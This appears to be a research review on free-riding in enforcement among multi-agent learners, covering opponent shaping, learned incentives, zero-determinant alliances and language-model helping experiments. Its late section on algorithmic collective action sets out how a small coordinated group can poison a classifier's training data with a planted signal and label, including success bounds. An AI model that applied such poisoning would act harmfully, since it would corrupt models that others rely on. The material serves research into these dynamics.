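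Heckathorn (1989) is more optimistic in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, finding that cooperation in enforcing was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in contributing, and concluding that hypocrisy may help collective action to emerge. A hypocrite presses others to contribute but does not contribute itself. A shaper that exploits naive learners, as SHAPER did in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, fits this description fairly well.

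Experiments can make enforcement a separate public good. In a 1986 experiment by Yamagishi, participants could contribute to a sanctioning system. A replication with 48 groups of four North Americans reproduced the main findings. Without a sanctioning system, the North American participants cooperated more than the original Japanese participants, but the predicted difference in contributions to a sanctioning system did not appear. How readily people cooperate may therefore be a poor predictor of how much they will spend on enforcement.

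### How much shaping would self-interested learners supply?

Whether learners can free-ride on others' shaping depends on how the shapers' efforts combine. The two models below illustrate this but do not come from experiments on shaping.

In the first, efforts add up. Player $i$ chooses an amount of shaping effort $e_i$, which costs it $e_i^2/2$ and gives 1 point per unit to each of the N players:

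$$u_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_j-\frac{e_i^2}{2}$$

An extra unit of effort brings player $i$ 1 point and takes away $e_i$ points, so the player stops at $e_i=1$. The same unit brings the group N points, so the best level for the group is $e_i=N$. Total effort is therefore N, but the best total for the group is N².

| Players (N) | Total effort chosen | Best total effort | Payoff each at chosen effort | Payoff each at best effort |
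|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 50 |

Every player keeps shaping in this model. A player's best effort is 1 whatever the others do, so total effort rises with the size of the group. But larger groups get a smaller share of the possible payoff, 75% with two players and 19% with ten. Shapers trained to maximise total reward would choose the effort level that is best for the group, because they would count everyone's gains.

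The constant benefit per unit of effort roughly matches a public goods game with $m$ fixed, where a shaper's return doesn't depend on group size. If the multiplier is fixed instead, that return falls as $1/N^2$. For example, if a unit of effort gives each player 1 point in a pair, it gives each player only 0.04 in a group of ten. The ten players then choose a total effort of 0.4, when 4 would be best, so a larger group gets less shaping overall.

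In the second model, one shaper is enough for everyone. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann introduced in 1985. If at least one player shapes, all N get a benefit of 1. Each player who shapes pays $c$, here 0.2. If each of the others fails to shape with probability $q$, a player gets $1-c$ for certain by shaping and $1-q^{N-1}$ on average by waiting. The two are equal when $q^{N-1}=c$, so the chance that nobody shapes is

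$$q^N=c^{N/(N-1)}$$

| Players (N) | Chance that a given player shapes | Chance that nobody shapes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

As the number of potential shapers grows, the chance that no one shapes rises toward 0.20, the ratio of cost to benefit, even though a single shaper would be enough.

The table assumes that all the players use the same probability, but separate naive learners wouldn't keep to it. If one of them starts to shape slightly more often, the others have less reason to shape, and as they cut back, the first has more reason to continue. They end up with one permanent shaper and N−1 free-riders. This is efficient because the group gets the full benefit while only one agent shapes, but that agent bears the whole burden. Agents that share parameters can't split into these roles unless they can tell their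 situations apart, so they would remain near the probabilities in the table.

The volunteer's dilemma fits only mild social dilemmas, where one shaper is enough. When a group needs two or more, a player who starts shaping alone ends up worse off, so a group with no shapers can remain without them indefinitely. Enough players would have to start shaping together, as a coalition.

### People often punish anyway

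Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay for enforcement against their self-interest. They put 112 students into groups of four. Each student got 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member. In the punishment condition, players saw everyone's contributions and could then assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

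Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others changed members every round. The displays shuffled the other players' contributions, so nobody could build up a personal reputation. All the students played both with and without punishment.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
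| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had. Without punishment, 53% of the same students contributed nothing.

The payoffs gave players an incentive for second-order free-riding. If three players contribute 20 tokens and the fourth keeps everything, the free-rider earns 44, compared with 32 if it had contributed too. Three punishment points take about 13 tokens from it, enough to make contributing the better choice. Suppose one player assigns all three points, for 4 tokens, and the free-rider contributes fully in the next round. In a fixed group, each of the other three then gains 8 tokens, which leaves the punisher 4 ahead and the two who didn't punish 8 ahead. In a changing group, the punisher loses its 4 tokens and strangers get the benefit.

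A self-interested player would therefore never punish in a changing group, nor in the last round of a fixed one. The students did punish in these cases, most heavily when someone had contributed far less than the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to strong negative emotions towards free-riders. A reinforcement learner that maximises its own reward has no such motive unless someone builds one in. The experiments are therefore good evidence that enforcement works when players are willing to punish, but poor evidence that artificial learners would punish.

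Punishers may also face retaliation. Nikiforakis ran a similar experiment in which players could punish those who had punished them. Contributions fell steadily, about as fast as without any punishment, in both fixed and changing groups. A shaper that punishes co-players that can retaliate has to consider how they will learn to respond.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether artificial agents will pay to help others. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent could either earn a local reward of 0.35 or pay a fee, $k$, to find out which option was unsafe for another agent. In a controlled version with scripted partners, the team succeeded only if the agent paid, so paying was in the agent's self-interest when its share of the team reward exceeded $0.35+k$. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to paying within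 0.03 of this threshold.

However, Opus 4.8 also paid in 46.3% of the decisions where it stood to lose by paying, and Fable 5 did so in 97.9%, although both understood the payoffs. The agent informs another's decision without changing how the other learns, so this is not opponent shaping. But it shows that we can't assume every language-model agent will free-ride when that is in its interest.

### Punishment that costs nothing

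Second-order free-riding disappears if punishing others doesn't leave the punisher worse off. Panchanathan and Boyd's 2004 paper *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* links the public good to mutual aid. Players help one another individually, but refuse to help those who didn't contribute to the public good. Refusing lets a player keep the resources that helping would have used, so players don't lose by enforcing contributions.

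Suppose that giving help takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient. A player who refuses to help a free-rider keeps 1 point and deprives the free-rider of 3. With $m=0.6$, the free-rider saved only 0.40 by not contributing, so a single refusal is more than enough to deter free-riding. Unlike withholding a public contribution, refusing help hurts only the free-rider.

The scheme needs reliable information about who contributed, and third parties must not mistake a justified refusal to help for selfishness. If getting that information lowers a player's payoff, players can free-ride by leaving the monitoring to others. They might also accept aid and never give any, unless others refuse to help them too. A comment in *Nature*, *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, questions whether the model solves the problem.

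Another possibility is to reward the enforcers. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests that second-order rewards may work better here than second-order punishment. In Oliver's practical example, charities publicly thank business leaders for getting their employees to donate. But somebody must then provide those rewards, although each further level may be less of a burden than the one below.

### When shaping brings private gains

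An extortioner has its own reason to shape, because it keeps more of the gains than the learners it steers, but it can't exclude others who free-ride on its work. Suppose a shaper in a group of four gets two naive learners to contribute while it keeps its own units, with the usual payoff steps. It gains 4 points compared with universal defection. A fourth player who also keeps its units gains the same 4 points without doing any shaping.

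If the extortioner gains more than it loses by shaping, it will still shape when nobody else does, but it would do better if somebody else did the shaping. Shaping stops being a public good only if the shaper can exclude bystanders from the benefits. In separate two-player games, for example, a learner cooperates only with the player who shaped it. Similarly, an agent that guards its own apple bush keeps the apples that intruders would have eaten.

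Private gains can also lead to too much shaping. In the extreme case described earlier, every shaper defects and every naive learner cooperates. In a group of five with one shaper, a naive learner that becomes a second shaper gains 1 point, but everyone else loses 2. Each later switcher also gains 1 point. Unless shaping itself lowers a learner's payoff by more than 1 point a round, each naive learner has a reason to switch, until no naive learners are left to exploit.

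Shapers then compete for naive learners much as fishing boats compete for fish. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues found that welfare fell when shapers became a majority in the prisoner's dilemma, though extra shapers raised welfare in snowdrift.

Competition can be harmful even with two players. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, this choice makes a good joint outcome easier to reach. In Chicken, each deployer can use an opponent-aware learner to make the other side give way, but if both do, the agents may drive straight at each other, the worst outcome.

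### How to measure it

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured second-order free-riding among opponent-shaping algorithms. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of shapers in each group and selected whole groups, so no agent could opt out of shaping while its partners continued. The companies in the InvestESG experiments shared one network, so none of them could opt out alone either.

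*Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, a study with human subjects by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, offers a useful template. Participants had a public good to pay for and could also make a voluntary contribution toward a system of sanctions. They kept this second contribution high when it was cheap relative to the benefits of the public good.

Shaping itself could be the contribution that learning agents choose whether to make. Each agent would have its own network and multiply its shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, with a penalty proportional to that number. It would learn the number from its own reward alone. With SHAPER, agents could instead give up some reward to keep their memory between episodes, which they need in order to follow what their co-players are learning. Selection would have to act on individual agents placed in new groups, since selecting whole groups would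 favor agents that give up reward for one another's benefit.

The experiment should vary N from 2 to at least 10 while keeping the payoff steps fixed, try several fees, and record how much each agent pays and earns. If efforts add up, spending per agent should stay roughly constant as N grows. If one shaper is enough, most agents should stop paying while one continues. If shapers mainly exploit naive learners, spending may rise as welfare falls.

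A fall in spending wouldn't prove free-riding, because shaping might have become less effective or harder to learn in a larger group. The researchers could check by placing each agent among naive learners, first as the only shaper and then with a second shaper that always pays. An agent is free-riding if it shapes when it is the only shaper, but stops and still collects the benefits when the other is present. To detect agents that keep shaping but do too little of it, the researchers would also need to find the fee payments that maximise the whole group's reward and compare them with what the agents choose.

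## Can agents learn to reward and punish each other without free-riding?

Agents can learn to reward and punish individual co-players, and in small groups this can be enough for cooperation. When several agents benefit from the same incentive, each does better if another agent provides it. The larger groups that kept cooperating did so mainly because their designers had given every agent an extra motive to reward or punish.

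### Learning whom to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, in which each agent has an ordinary policy network and a second network called the incentive function. The incentive function gives each co-player a separate reward based on the situation and the co-players' actions. These rewards are never negative, so LIO agents can reward each other but not punish each other.

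Let $g_{ij}$ be the reward that player $i$ gives player $j$. Player $j$ learns from its reward in the game plus everything the others give it, and updates its policy from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$. All the agents then play again with their new policies. Player $i$ adjusts the parameters of its incentive function, $\psi^i$, to maximise

$$V^i(\hat\theta)\;-\;c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i}|g_{ij,t}|\Big]$$

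The first term is player $i$'s return from the game itself after the others have learned. The second is the total it paid out beforehand, multiplied by a weight $c$. Only the incentive function learns from this cost, and the policy ignores it. The gradient of the first term has a separate part for each co-player:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\psi^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}V^i$$

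This works even in the one-shot public goods game, where LOLA's shaping term is zero. With the payoffs from the three-player example, player 2's gradient becomes $-1+g_{12}+g_{32}$, where the last two terms are what players 1 and 3 pay it for contributing. Player 1 can now change what player 2 learns. Its own gradient for $g_{12}$ is

$$2\eta-c\,p_2$$

where $\eta$ is player 2's step size and $p_2$ its probability of contributing. The benefit is multiplied by $\eta$ because LIO counts the effect of only one update, even though player 2's new policy will last much longer. The payment counts immediately. If $\eta=0.1$ and $c=1$, player 1 raises its payment only while player 2 contributes less than 20% of the time, and cuts it above that. The contribution rate then swings around 20% instead of settling. It can stay near 100% only if $c$ is below 0.2.

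This may be why Yang and colleagues found LIO sensitive to the cost weight $c$. If it was too high, rewards fell to zero before the agents could learn their effects, and they warned that without a cost, agents might give rewards that served no purpose. They set $c$ to 0.0001 in one game and to zero in the prisoner's dilemma. Their proof that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in that game also leaves out the cost. In these cases, the giver learns as if rewards cost little or nothing to give, which removes most of the incentive to leave the rewarding to others.

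### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, a player can leave through a door and earn 10 points, but only if enough other players pull a lever, and each player who pulls it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 with two players and one lever-puller, and 8 with three players and two lever-pullers. LIO agents came close to both over 20 runs, while ordinary learners had negative totals. Giving ordinary learners a "give reward" action helped only sometimes, because the benefit of giving a reward arrives in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it.

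LIO also solved a five-player version in which three players must pull the lever. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that LIO scales well, since its computation grows linearly with the number of agents. But Escape Room gives agents little reason to free-ride on payments. With two or three players, only one agent leaves through the door, so nobody else benefits from its payments. With five, two agents can leave, so one could let the other pay. Even then, an agent that paid all three lever-pullers itself would spend little more than 3 points to earn 10.

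In Cleanup, a grid world like CleanUp-lite, two LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise it. But with only two agents, no third player could free-ride on the incentives.

An agent doesn't always gain from the rewards another agent gives it. In an Escape Room variant where only one player could give rewards, the other was an ordinary learner that would have scored 0 by standing still. The ordinary learner averaged below 0 because, once it had learned to pull the lever, it often kept pulling when the rewards no longer made up for what it lost by pulling. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LIO agent defected while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating.

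### Keeping a separate account for each co-player

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use the moves a game already provides instead of adding payments. Their agent, the Reciprocator, measures how much co-player $i$'s action helped or hurt it. To do this, it compares its expected return after that action with its average expected return over everything $i$ might have done, holding all other actions fixed:

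$$I_{i\to R}=Q^R(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a^i\sim\pi^i}\left[Q^R(s,(a^{-i},a^i))\right]$$

It measures its own influence on $i$ in the same way and keeps a running balance:

$$B_i(t)=B_i(t-1)+I_{i\to R}(t)-I_{R\to i}(t)$$

A positive balance means the Reciprocator owes $i$ a favour. At each step it gets an extra reward of $B_i(t-1)\,I_{R\to i}(t)$, which is positive when it helps a co-player it owes or hurts one that has harmed it. Its own influence on $i$ is subtracted from the balance, so it can stop rewarding or punishing $i$ once it has reciprocated.

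This separates co-players that Advantage Alignment's N-player formula combines. In the same three-player example, players 1 and 2 contribute in the first round and player 3 does not. Player 1 gets 1 point more than expected from player 2's action and 1 point less than expected from player 3's. Player 1's contribution helps each of them by 1 point, so its balance is 0 with player 2 and −2 with player 3. Player 1 therefore has a reason to punish player 3 but not to hurt player 2.

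Keeping a separate account of each co-player helps only if a player can also act toward each one separately, which isn't possible in the public goods game. If we extend the method by adding up the extra rewards for all co-players, contributing in the next round earns player 1 −2 and keeping its units earns +2, so it withholds from both co-players.

Zhou and colleagues defined their games for $n$ agents but tested only pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator scored −1.03 against a naive learner, which scored −1.06. M-FOS, which had exploited naive learners heavily, gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 while the Reciprocator scored −1.06. In the coin game, two Reciprocators learned to collect their own coins.

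The Reciprocator gives up points in the game when it sanctions another agent. There is no separate penalty for sanctioning, and the experiments didn't vary how many points it had to give up. Zhou and colleagues chose the weight on its extra reward for reciprocating by hand, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the coin game, so losing enough points would outweigh that reward. Even at a weight of 5, the motive to reciprocate sometimes faded. Once a naive learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The learner then defected more often, which restored the motive, and the cycle repeated.

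Learners would also need more information in a larger group. Lee and colleagues class both LIO and the Reciprocator as methods that need information about their opponent at every update. A Reciprocator with nine co-players would have to observe all their actions and rewards, and estimate how much it influences each of them and how much each influences it.

### Cheap incentives and pressure to conform

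*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested incentives in groups of up to ten agents. Each agent could reward or punish any other, giving up 0.1 points for each point it added or took away. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiments gave up tokens at a much higher rate, 4 to remove about 13.

The price determines when a lone payer can profit. A payer that loses 1 point for each point it gives needs an $m$ above one half. If each point costs it $c$ instead, it pays $c(1-m)$ to gain $m$, so it profits when

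$$m>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The last column applies this to games in which the multiplier stays at 1.2, so that $m$ falls as the group grows.

| Price of giving 1 point ($c$) | Minimum $m$ | Largest group, $r=1.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 121 |

Cheap incentives thus make paying profitable in much larger groups. But they don't remove second-order free-riding, which Dong and colleagues analyse in a ten-player public goods game with four strategies. Contributors pay towards the good, defectors don't, punishers contribute and also pay $k$ to punish defectors, and nonparticipants take a fixed payoff instead. An agent's gradient towards punishing, minus its gradient towards merely contributing, is

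$$-k\sum_{j\neq i}\theta^{j,D}$$

where $\theta^{j,D}$ is player $j$'s probability of defecting. This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so agents learn to leave punishment to others at any positive price. Doubling $k$ doubles the pull. Once the punishers have gone, defection spreads, and no starting mixture leads to lasting cooperation.

Dong and colleagues address this with homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. They add a training term that encourages agents who behave alike in the game to give similar incentives. In the ten-player model, contributors and punishers behave alike, so with probability 0.2 the less common of the two switches to the more common. As a result, the group reaches lasting cooperation from some starting mixtures. Such mixtures still existed when they varied the model's parameters by 20%, one at a time, but they didn't test much higher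 prices. If most contributors don't punish, homophily also discourages the few who do. Even with strong homophily, only about 40% of the possible mixtures led to cooperation.

In grid worlds, the program groups agents by their recent behavior, such as how much they have cleaned or harvested. It then trains each agent to treat every third party the way similar agents do. This has no effect when there are only two agents, because there is no third party.

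Dong and colleagues ran five seeds with three, five and ten agents in Cleanup, and with ten in Harvest, a game much like Commons Harvest. Agents trained with homophily learned to cooperate reliably. LIO learned quickly with three agents but did worse in larger groups. The Cleanup maps and growth rates also changed with the number of agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

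The five-agent Cleanup run clearly shows free-riding on incentives. After about 2 million steps, one agent was rewarding the cleaners while two others collected apples without doing so, and the group's total reward oscillated. By about 3.9 million steps, all three harvesters were rewarding the two cleaners. The difference in how much the harvesters gave is stronger evidence of free-riding than the oscillation. The oscillation alone would be weak evidence, since the LIO calculation above produces similar swings even when only one agent gives rewards.

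Dong and colleagues deducted 0.1 points from an agent for each point of incentive it gave. They chose this amount because agents were unwilling to give incentives when the deduction was much larger, and gave many more when it was much smaller. They also stopped agents from counting the rewards they received from each other when learning whom to reward. Without this restriction, agents learned to reward each other constantly, since two agents that each give the other 1 point both gain 0.9 points without picking an apple.

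### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives agents a motive to join in punishment that the group already practises. Every agent can see who punished whom and in what circumstances. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. It then gets an extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't, but no penalty for failing to punish.

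Agents punish by zapping. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and takes away 10 points. The punisher gives up at least the time it could have spent eating or working. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test what happens as the punisher has to give up more. In one test they set the extra reward for a justified punishment to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, so an agent that had to choose between the two would do better to take the apple.

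The agents played two games in which they had to divide up work and also agree on which work to do. In one, berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. The agents' networks shared no parameters.

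In both games, agents with the extra motive coordinated better and earned more than those without it, even after counting the harm from being punished. They zapped each other about as often as agents without the motive in the berry game, and more often in the pollution game. But their targets changed, so agents had more to lose by free-riding or planting the wrong colour.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents a motive to follow the group but did not specify the norm, so bad norms could develop too. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which nobody preferred, because early chance behaviour had made that the approved choice.

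When the classifier kept learning throughout training, returns rose early and then fell, possibly because once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved of. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore froze the classifier partway through training. Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents that saw every sanction.

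### Which ingredients recover cooperation?

The ability to target individuals isn't enough on its own. Vinitsky and colleagues' ordinary learners could zap the same individuals as the agents with the extra motive, but they earned less. Letting agents reward others at little loss to themselves isn't enough either. When Dong and colleagues removed homophily, their agents could still reward any individual for a loss of 0.1, but they did worse than every other method tested in Cleanup with five or ten agents.

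Built-in motives made the largest difference in these larger groups. Targeting still matters because it directs rewards and punishments at the right agent, and the motive is easier to sustain when agents give up little of their own reward to act on it. Shared norms help agents punish the same behaviour, but an agent that knows the norm may still leave the punishing to others. LIO shows that self-interest can be enough when the agent giving the reward gets most of the benefit, as in Escape Room.

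However, every agent in the successful groups had the motive, and neither study removed it from just one agent. In Dong and colleagues' ten-player model, an agent without the motive would still benefit when the others punished defectors, and it would avoid losing $k$ for each defector it didn't punish. A built-in motive stops agents from learning to free-ride, but a designer could still gain by deploying an agent without it.

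### Language models that already help others

Language models may already have some tendency to help, from training on human writing and from further training. Malenfant's experiments test whether they will help another agent at a loss to themselves, a precondition for rewarding or punishing one on the same terms. The agents in these experiments could not sanction each other.

Most of the results come from models that were only prompted, which means they were told the fee but weren't trained on the outcomes. When two copies of a model played the full game, each could pay a fee for information that could protect its partner, and they paid less often as the fee rose. Claude Opus 4.8 got the information in every case when it was free, and in 13.3% of cases at a fee of 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 98.9% at a fee of 0.15 to 4.4% at 0.40. Fable 5 had nearly always paid when its partners were scripted,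 even when it stood to lose by doing so, but in the full game it paid in 5.6% of cases at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40. A prompted model's willingness to help in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

Optimising a model's instructions can improve its team's score while removing its helpful behaviour. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions according to its results, on Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most attractive option had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When the pattern changed, team success fell to 12.5% in one version of the game and zero in another.

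Malenfant then developed CREDIT, which replays the same situation with and without the purchased information and rewards a model for the difference the information makes. Muse Spark and Opus learned to buy the information, pass it on and use it, and kept doing so when the pattern changed. Smaller open-weight models also learned to buy it, but often didn't use the warnings they received.

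## What can a coalition of shapers do that a single shaper cannot?

A coalition can put more pressure on the other players than any member could alone. For one class of fixed strategies, a simple formula gives the extra pressure. Members can also agree to shape the other players more than each would out of self-interest, but each then has a reason to break the agreement.

### Strategies that tie payoffs together

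A zero-determinant strategy lets one player force a linear relation between its own average payoff and that of its co-players, whatever they do. Press and Dyson discovered these strategies in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Hilbe and colleagues extended them to groups, in a preprint of *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014). Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s average payoff over a very long game, and $\pi_{-i}$ the average for its co-players. Player $i$ chooses a slope $s$ and a baseline payoff $l$, and enforces

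$$\pi_{-i}=s\,\pi_i+(1-s)\,l$$

It does this by correcting its own behaviour after every round. It takes its last move, 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping, and contributes next time with probability

$$\text{last move}+\phi\left[s\,\pi_i+(1-s)\,l-\pi_{-i}\right]$$

where the payoffs are those of the last round and $\phi$ is a positive number. If the co-players have just earned more than the relation allows, the bracket is negative and the player becomes less likely to contribute. The corrections can't keep adding up in one direction, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Over $M$ rounds, the average departure from the relation is therefore at most $1/(\phi M)$, which vanishes in a long game.

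With a slope of 1, the player matches its co-players' average payoff, as in proportional tit-for-tat. An extortioner uses a slope $s$ between 0 and 1 and sets the baseline at the mutual-defection payoff, so its co-players gain only a fraction $s$ of what it gains. A generous player sets the baseline at the full-cooperation payoff and bears more of any shortfall than its co-players do. A slope of 0 fixes the co-players' average payoff.

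Group size limits these strategies because a single player can withhold only its own contribution. If an extortioner keeps its unit while all its co-players contribute, they earn only 1 point less than it does, and it can't push them any lower because it is already defecting. In a large group, that 1 point is small beside the $(N-1)m$ points that everyone receives, so a lone extortioner's maximum advantage shrinks as the group grows. Fixing the co-players' average is even harder. At $m=0.6$, one player can do it only in groups of up to three.

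Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, reached similar conclusions by a different proof. They found that adding players or raising the multiplier weakens a lone controller. With a higher multiplier, co-players gain more from one another's contributions, so the co-players depend less on the controller.

### What an alliance adds

Now let $k$ players use the same zero-determinant strategy. Each enforces its relation against the average of all its co-players, including the other allies. Adding up these relations and collecting the allies' payoffs on one side gives a relation between the allies' average and the outsiders' average, with the same baseline and a new slope:

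$$s_A=\frac{s(N-1)-(k-1)}{N-k}$$

If $s$ is below 1, $s_A$ is lower still, so the same individual strategy has a more unequal effect when more players use it. In the linear public goods game, the most that allies can gain for each point gained by outsiders is

$$\frac{(N-k)\,m}{(N-k)\,m-1}$$

This depends only on $m$ and the number of outsiders. In a group of ten with $m=0.6$, it rises from 1.23 for a lone extortioner to 1.5 for an alliance of five and 6 for an alliance of eight. No ally has to play more harshly than the lone extortioner.

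The limit disappears once $(N-k)m$ is 1 or less, because the outsiders then can't profit from contributing among themselves and any gain has to come through the alliance. At $m=0.6$, the alliance can leave out only one player. With the multiplier fixed at 1.2, two allies in a group of ten are enough, because the eight outsiders would lose by cooperating on their own.

That second result is much less useful to shapers than it looks, because the formula concerns the outsiders' average payoff, while each naive learner follows its own. Two allies react far too weakly to make contributing worthwhile for any one of the eight outsiders, so the outsiders would learn to defect and the allies would have nothing to extort.

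Alliances also gain little in a volunteer's dilemma. If the benefit is 1 and a volunteer loses 0.2, an outsider can always secure 0.8 by volunteering. Each ally can get at most 1, which is 1.25 times as much, however many allies there are.

### Nine allies and one outsider

When there is only one outsider, its individual best reply is also the outsiders' collective best reply. The table shows Hilbe and colleagues' strategies in a group of ten with nine allies and $m=0.6$. The extortionate and generous allies both use $s=0.926$, which makes $s_A$ one third. Payoffs are long-run averages per round.

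| The allies' strategy | Outsider always contributes: each ally / outsider | Outsider never contributes: each ally / outsider |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extortionate | 1.27 / 0.42 | 0 / 0 |
| Fair | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Generous | 5 / 5 | 3.73 / 4.58 |

The extortionate allies get three times as much as the outsider but only about a quarter of what they could have had, because they also withhold contributions from each other. The generous alliance gives the outsider the same incentive to contribute, 0.42 points a round, and everyone gets 5. It also loses much less if the outsider never learns.

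Hilbe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated alliances in groups of seven against players with random strategies. Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, fair alliances reduced inequality, and generous alliances, if large enough, earned the most for their own members. According to *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, evolutionary studies of these strategies also indicate that large-scale cooperation requires alliances.

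Generosity can be self-enforcing too. If nine players in a group of ten are generous, the tenth can't do better than join them, provided $s$ is above 0.889. At lower values of $s$, the allies are so generous that they invite free-riding. The last outsider has no such incentive to join an extortionate alliance. It gets 0.42 by contributing and would get nothing by joining, because ten extortioners end up in mutual defection.

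### Collectives that steer one learner

A coalition can also influence a learner through its training data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) consider a firm that trains a classifier on records from many people. A fraction $\alpha$ of them agree to alter their records, for example by adding an unusual character to their résumés and attaching a chosen label. They succeed if the classifier then gives that label to other résumés containing the character.

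Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap, on those records, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the chosen label. If the classifier is optimal for the data it receives, the collective's success rate $S$ satisfies

$$S(\alpha)\;\geq\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

If one ordinary record in a thousand contains the signal and $\Delta$ is at its maximum of 1, a coalition of about 1% of the population is enough to guarantee 90% success.

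Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each résumé with IT skills. In more than 2,000 training runs, collectives that changed both text and labels had near-perfect success with fewer than 100 résumés, while those that could change only the text needed a few hundred. Scrambling some of the other labels in the data lowered the number of résumés needed, which supports the theory's prediction that a collective competes with the strongest alternative pattern attached to its signal.

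A collective's coordination can matter more than its size. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had some members of a collective insert the wrong character into their résumés or put it in the wrong place. In some settings, the collective's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective making up 0.25% of the population, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than one twice as large with 40% making mistakes.

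Separate collectives can help or obstruct each other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived a bound with a penalty for other collectives that attach a different label to the same signal. Their later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), works out the case of equal-sized collectives, such as four with 10% of the population each. If they attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one collective of 40%. If their signals are unrelated, each has only its own 10%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, none has any guarantee of success. In simulations with a total share of 40%, the average guaranteed success rate was 0.97 for four similar-sized collectives that agreed on a label, and close to zero for four that disagreed.

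Battiloro and colleagues also trained two kinds of classifier on altered data. Success met or exceeded the bound in 118 of 120 comparisons. The test was less demanding than this suggests, because the bound did not guarantee any success in 17 of the 60 configurations.

These collectives need a much smaller share of the population than reciprocating shapers, who need about 44% of a large group at $m=0.6$. All of a collective's altered records go into one model, whereas shapers in a group must influence several learners, each with its own experience. A collective can also choose a signal that hardly anyone else uses. By contrast, co-players in a public goods game already have plenty of evidence about contributing, because they lose $1-m$ each time they contribute.

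Teaching them to contribute is therefore more like what Battiloro and colleagues call unplanting, in which a collective tries to remove an association that the rest of the data supports. Removing it gets harder as the share of data from outside the collective grows.

Free-riding is possible here too, because once a collective has taught the classifier to reward a signal, anyone who knows the signal can use it without having helped plant it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the problems that later studies of these collectives have identified.

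### Would the members stay?

In the additive effort model from earlier, a player who supplies effort $e$ gives every player $e$ points and loses $e^2/2$ points, so a player acting alone supplies 1 unit. If $k$ players form a coalition and maximise their combined payoff, each unit a member supplies is worth $k$ points to the coalition, so each member supplies $k$ units, while outsiders still supply 1.

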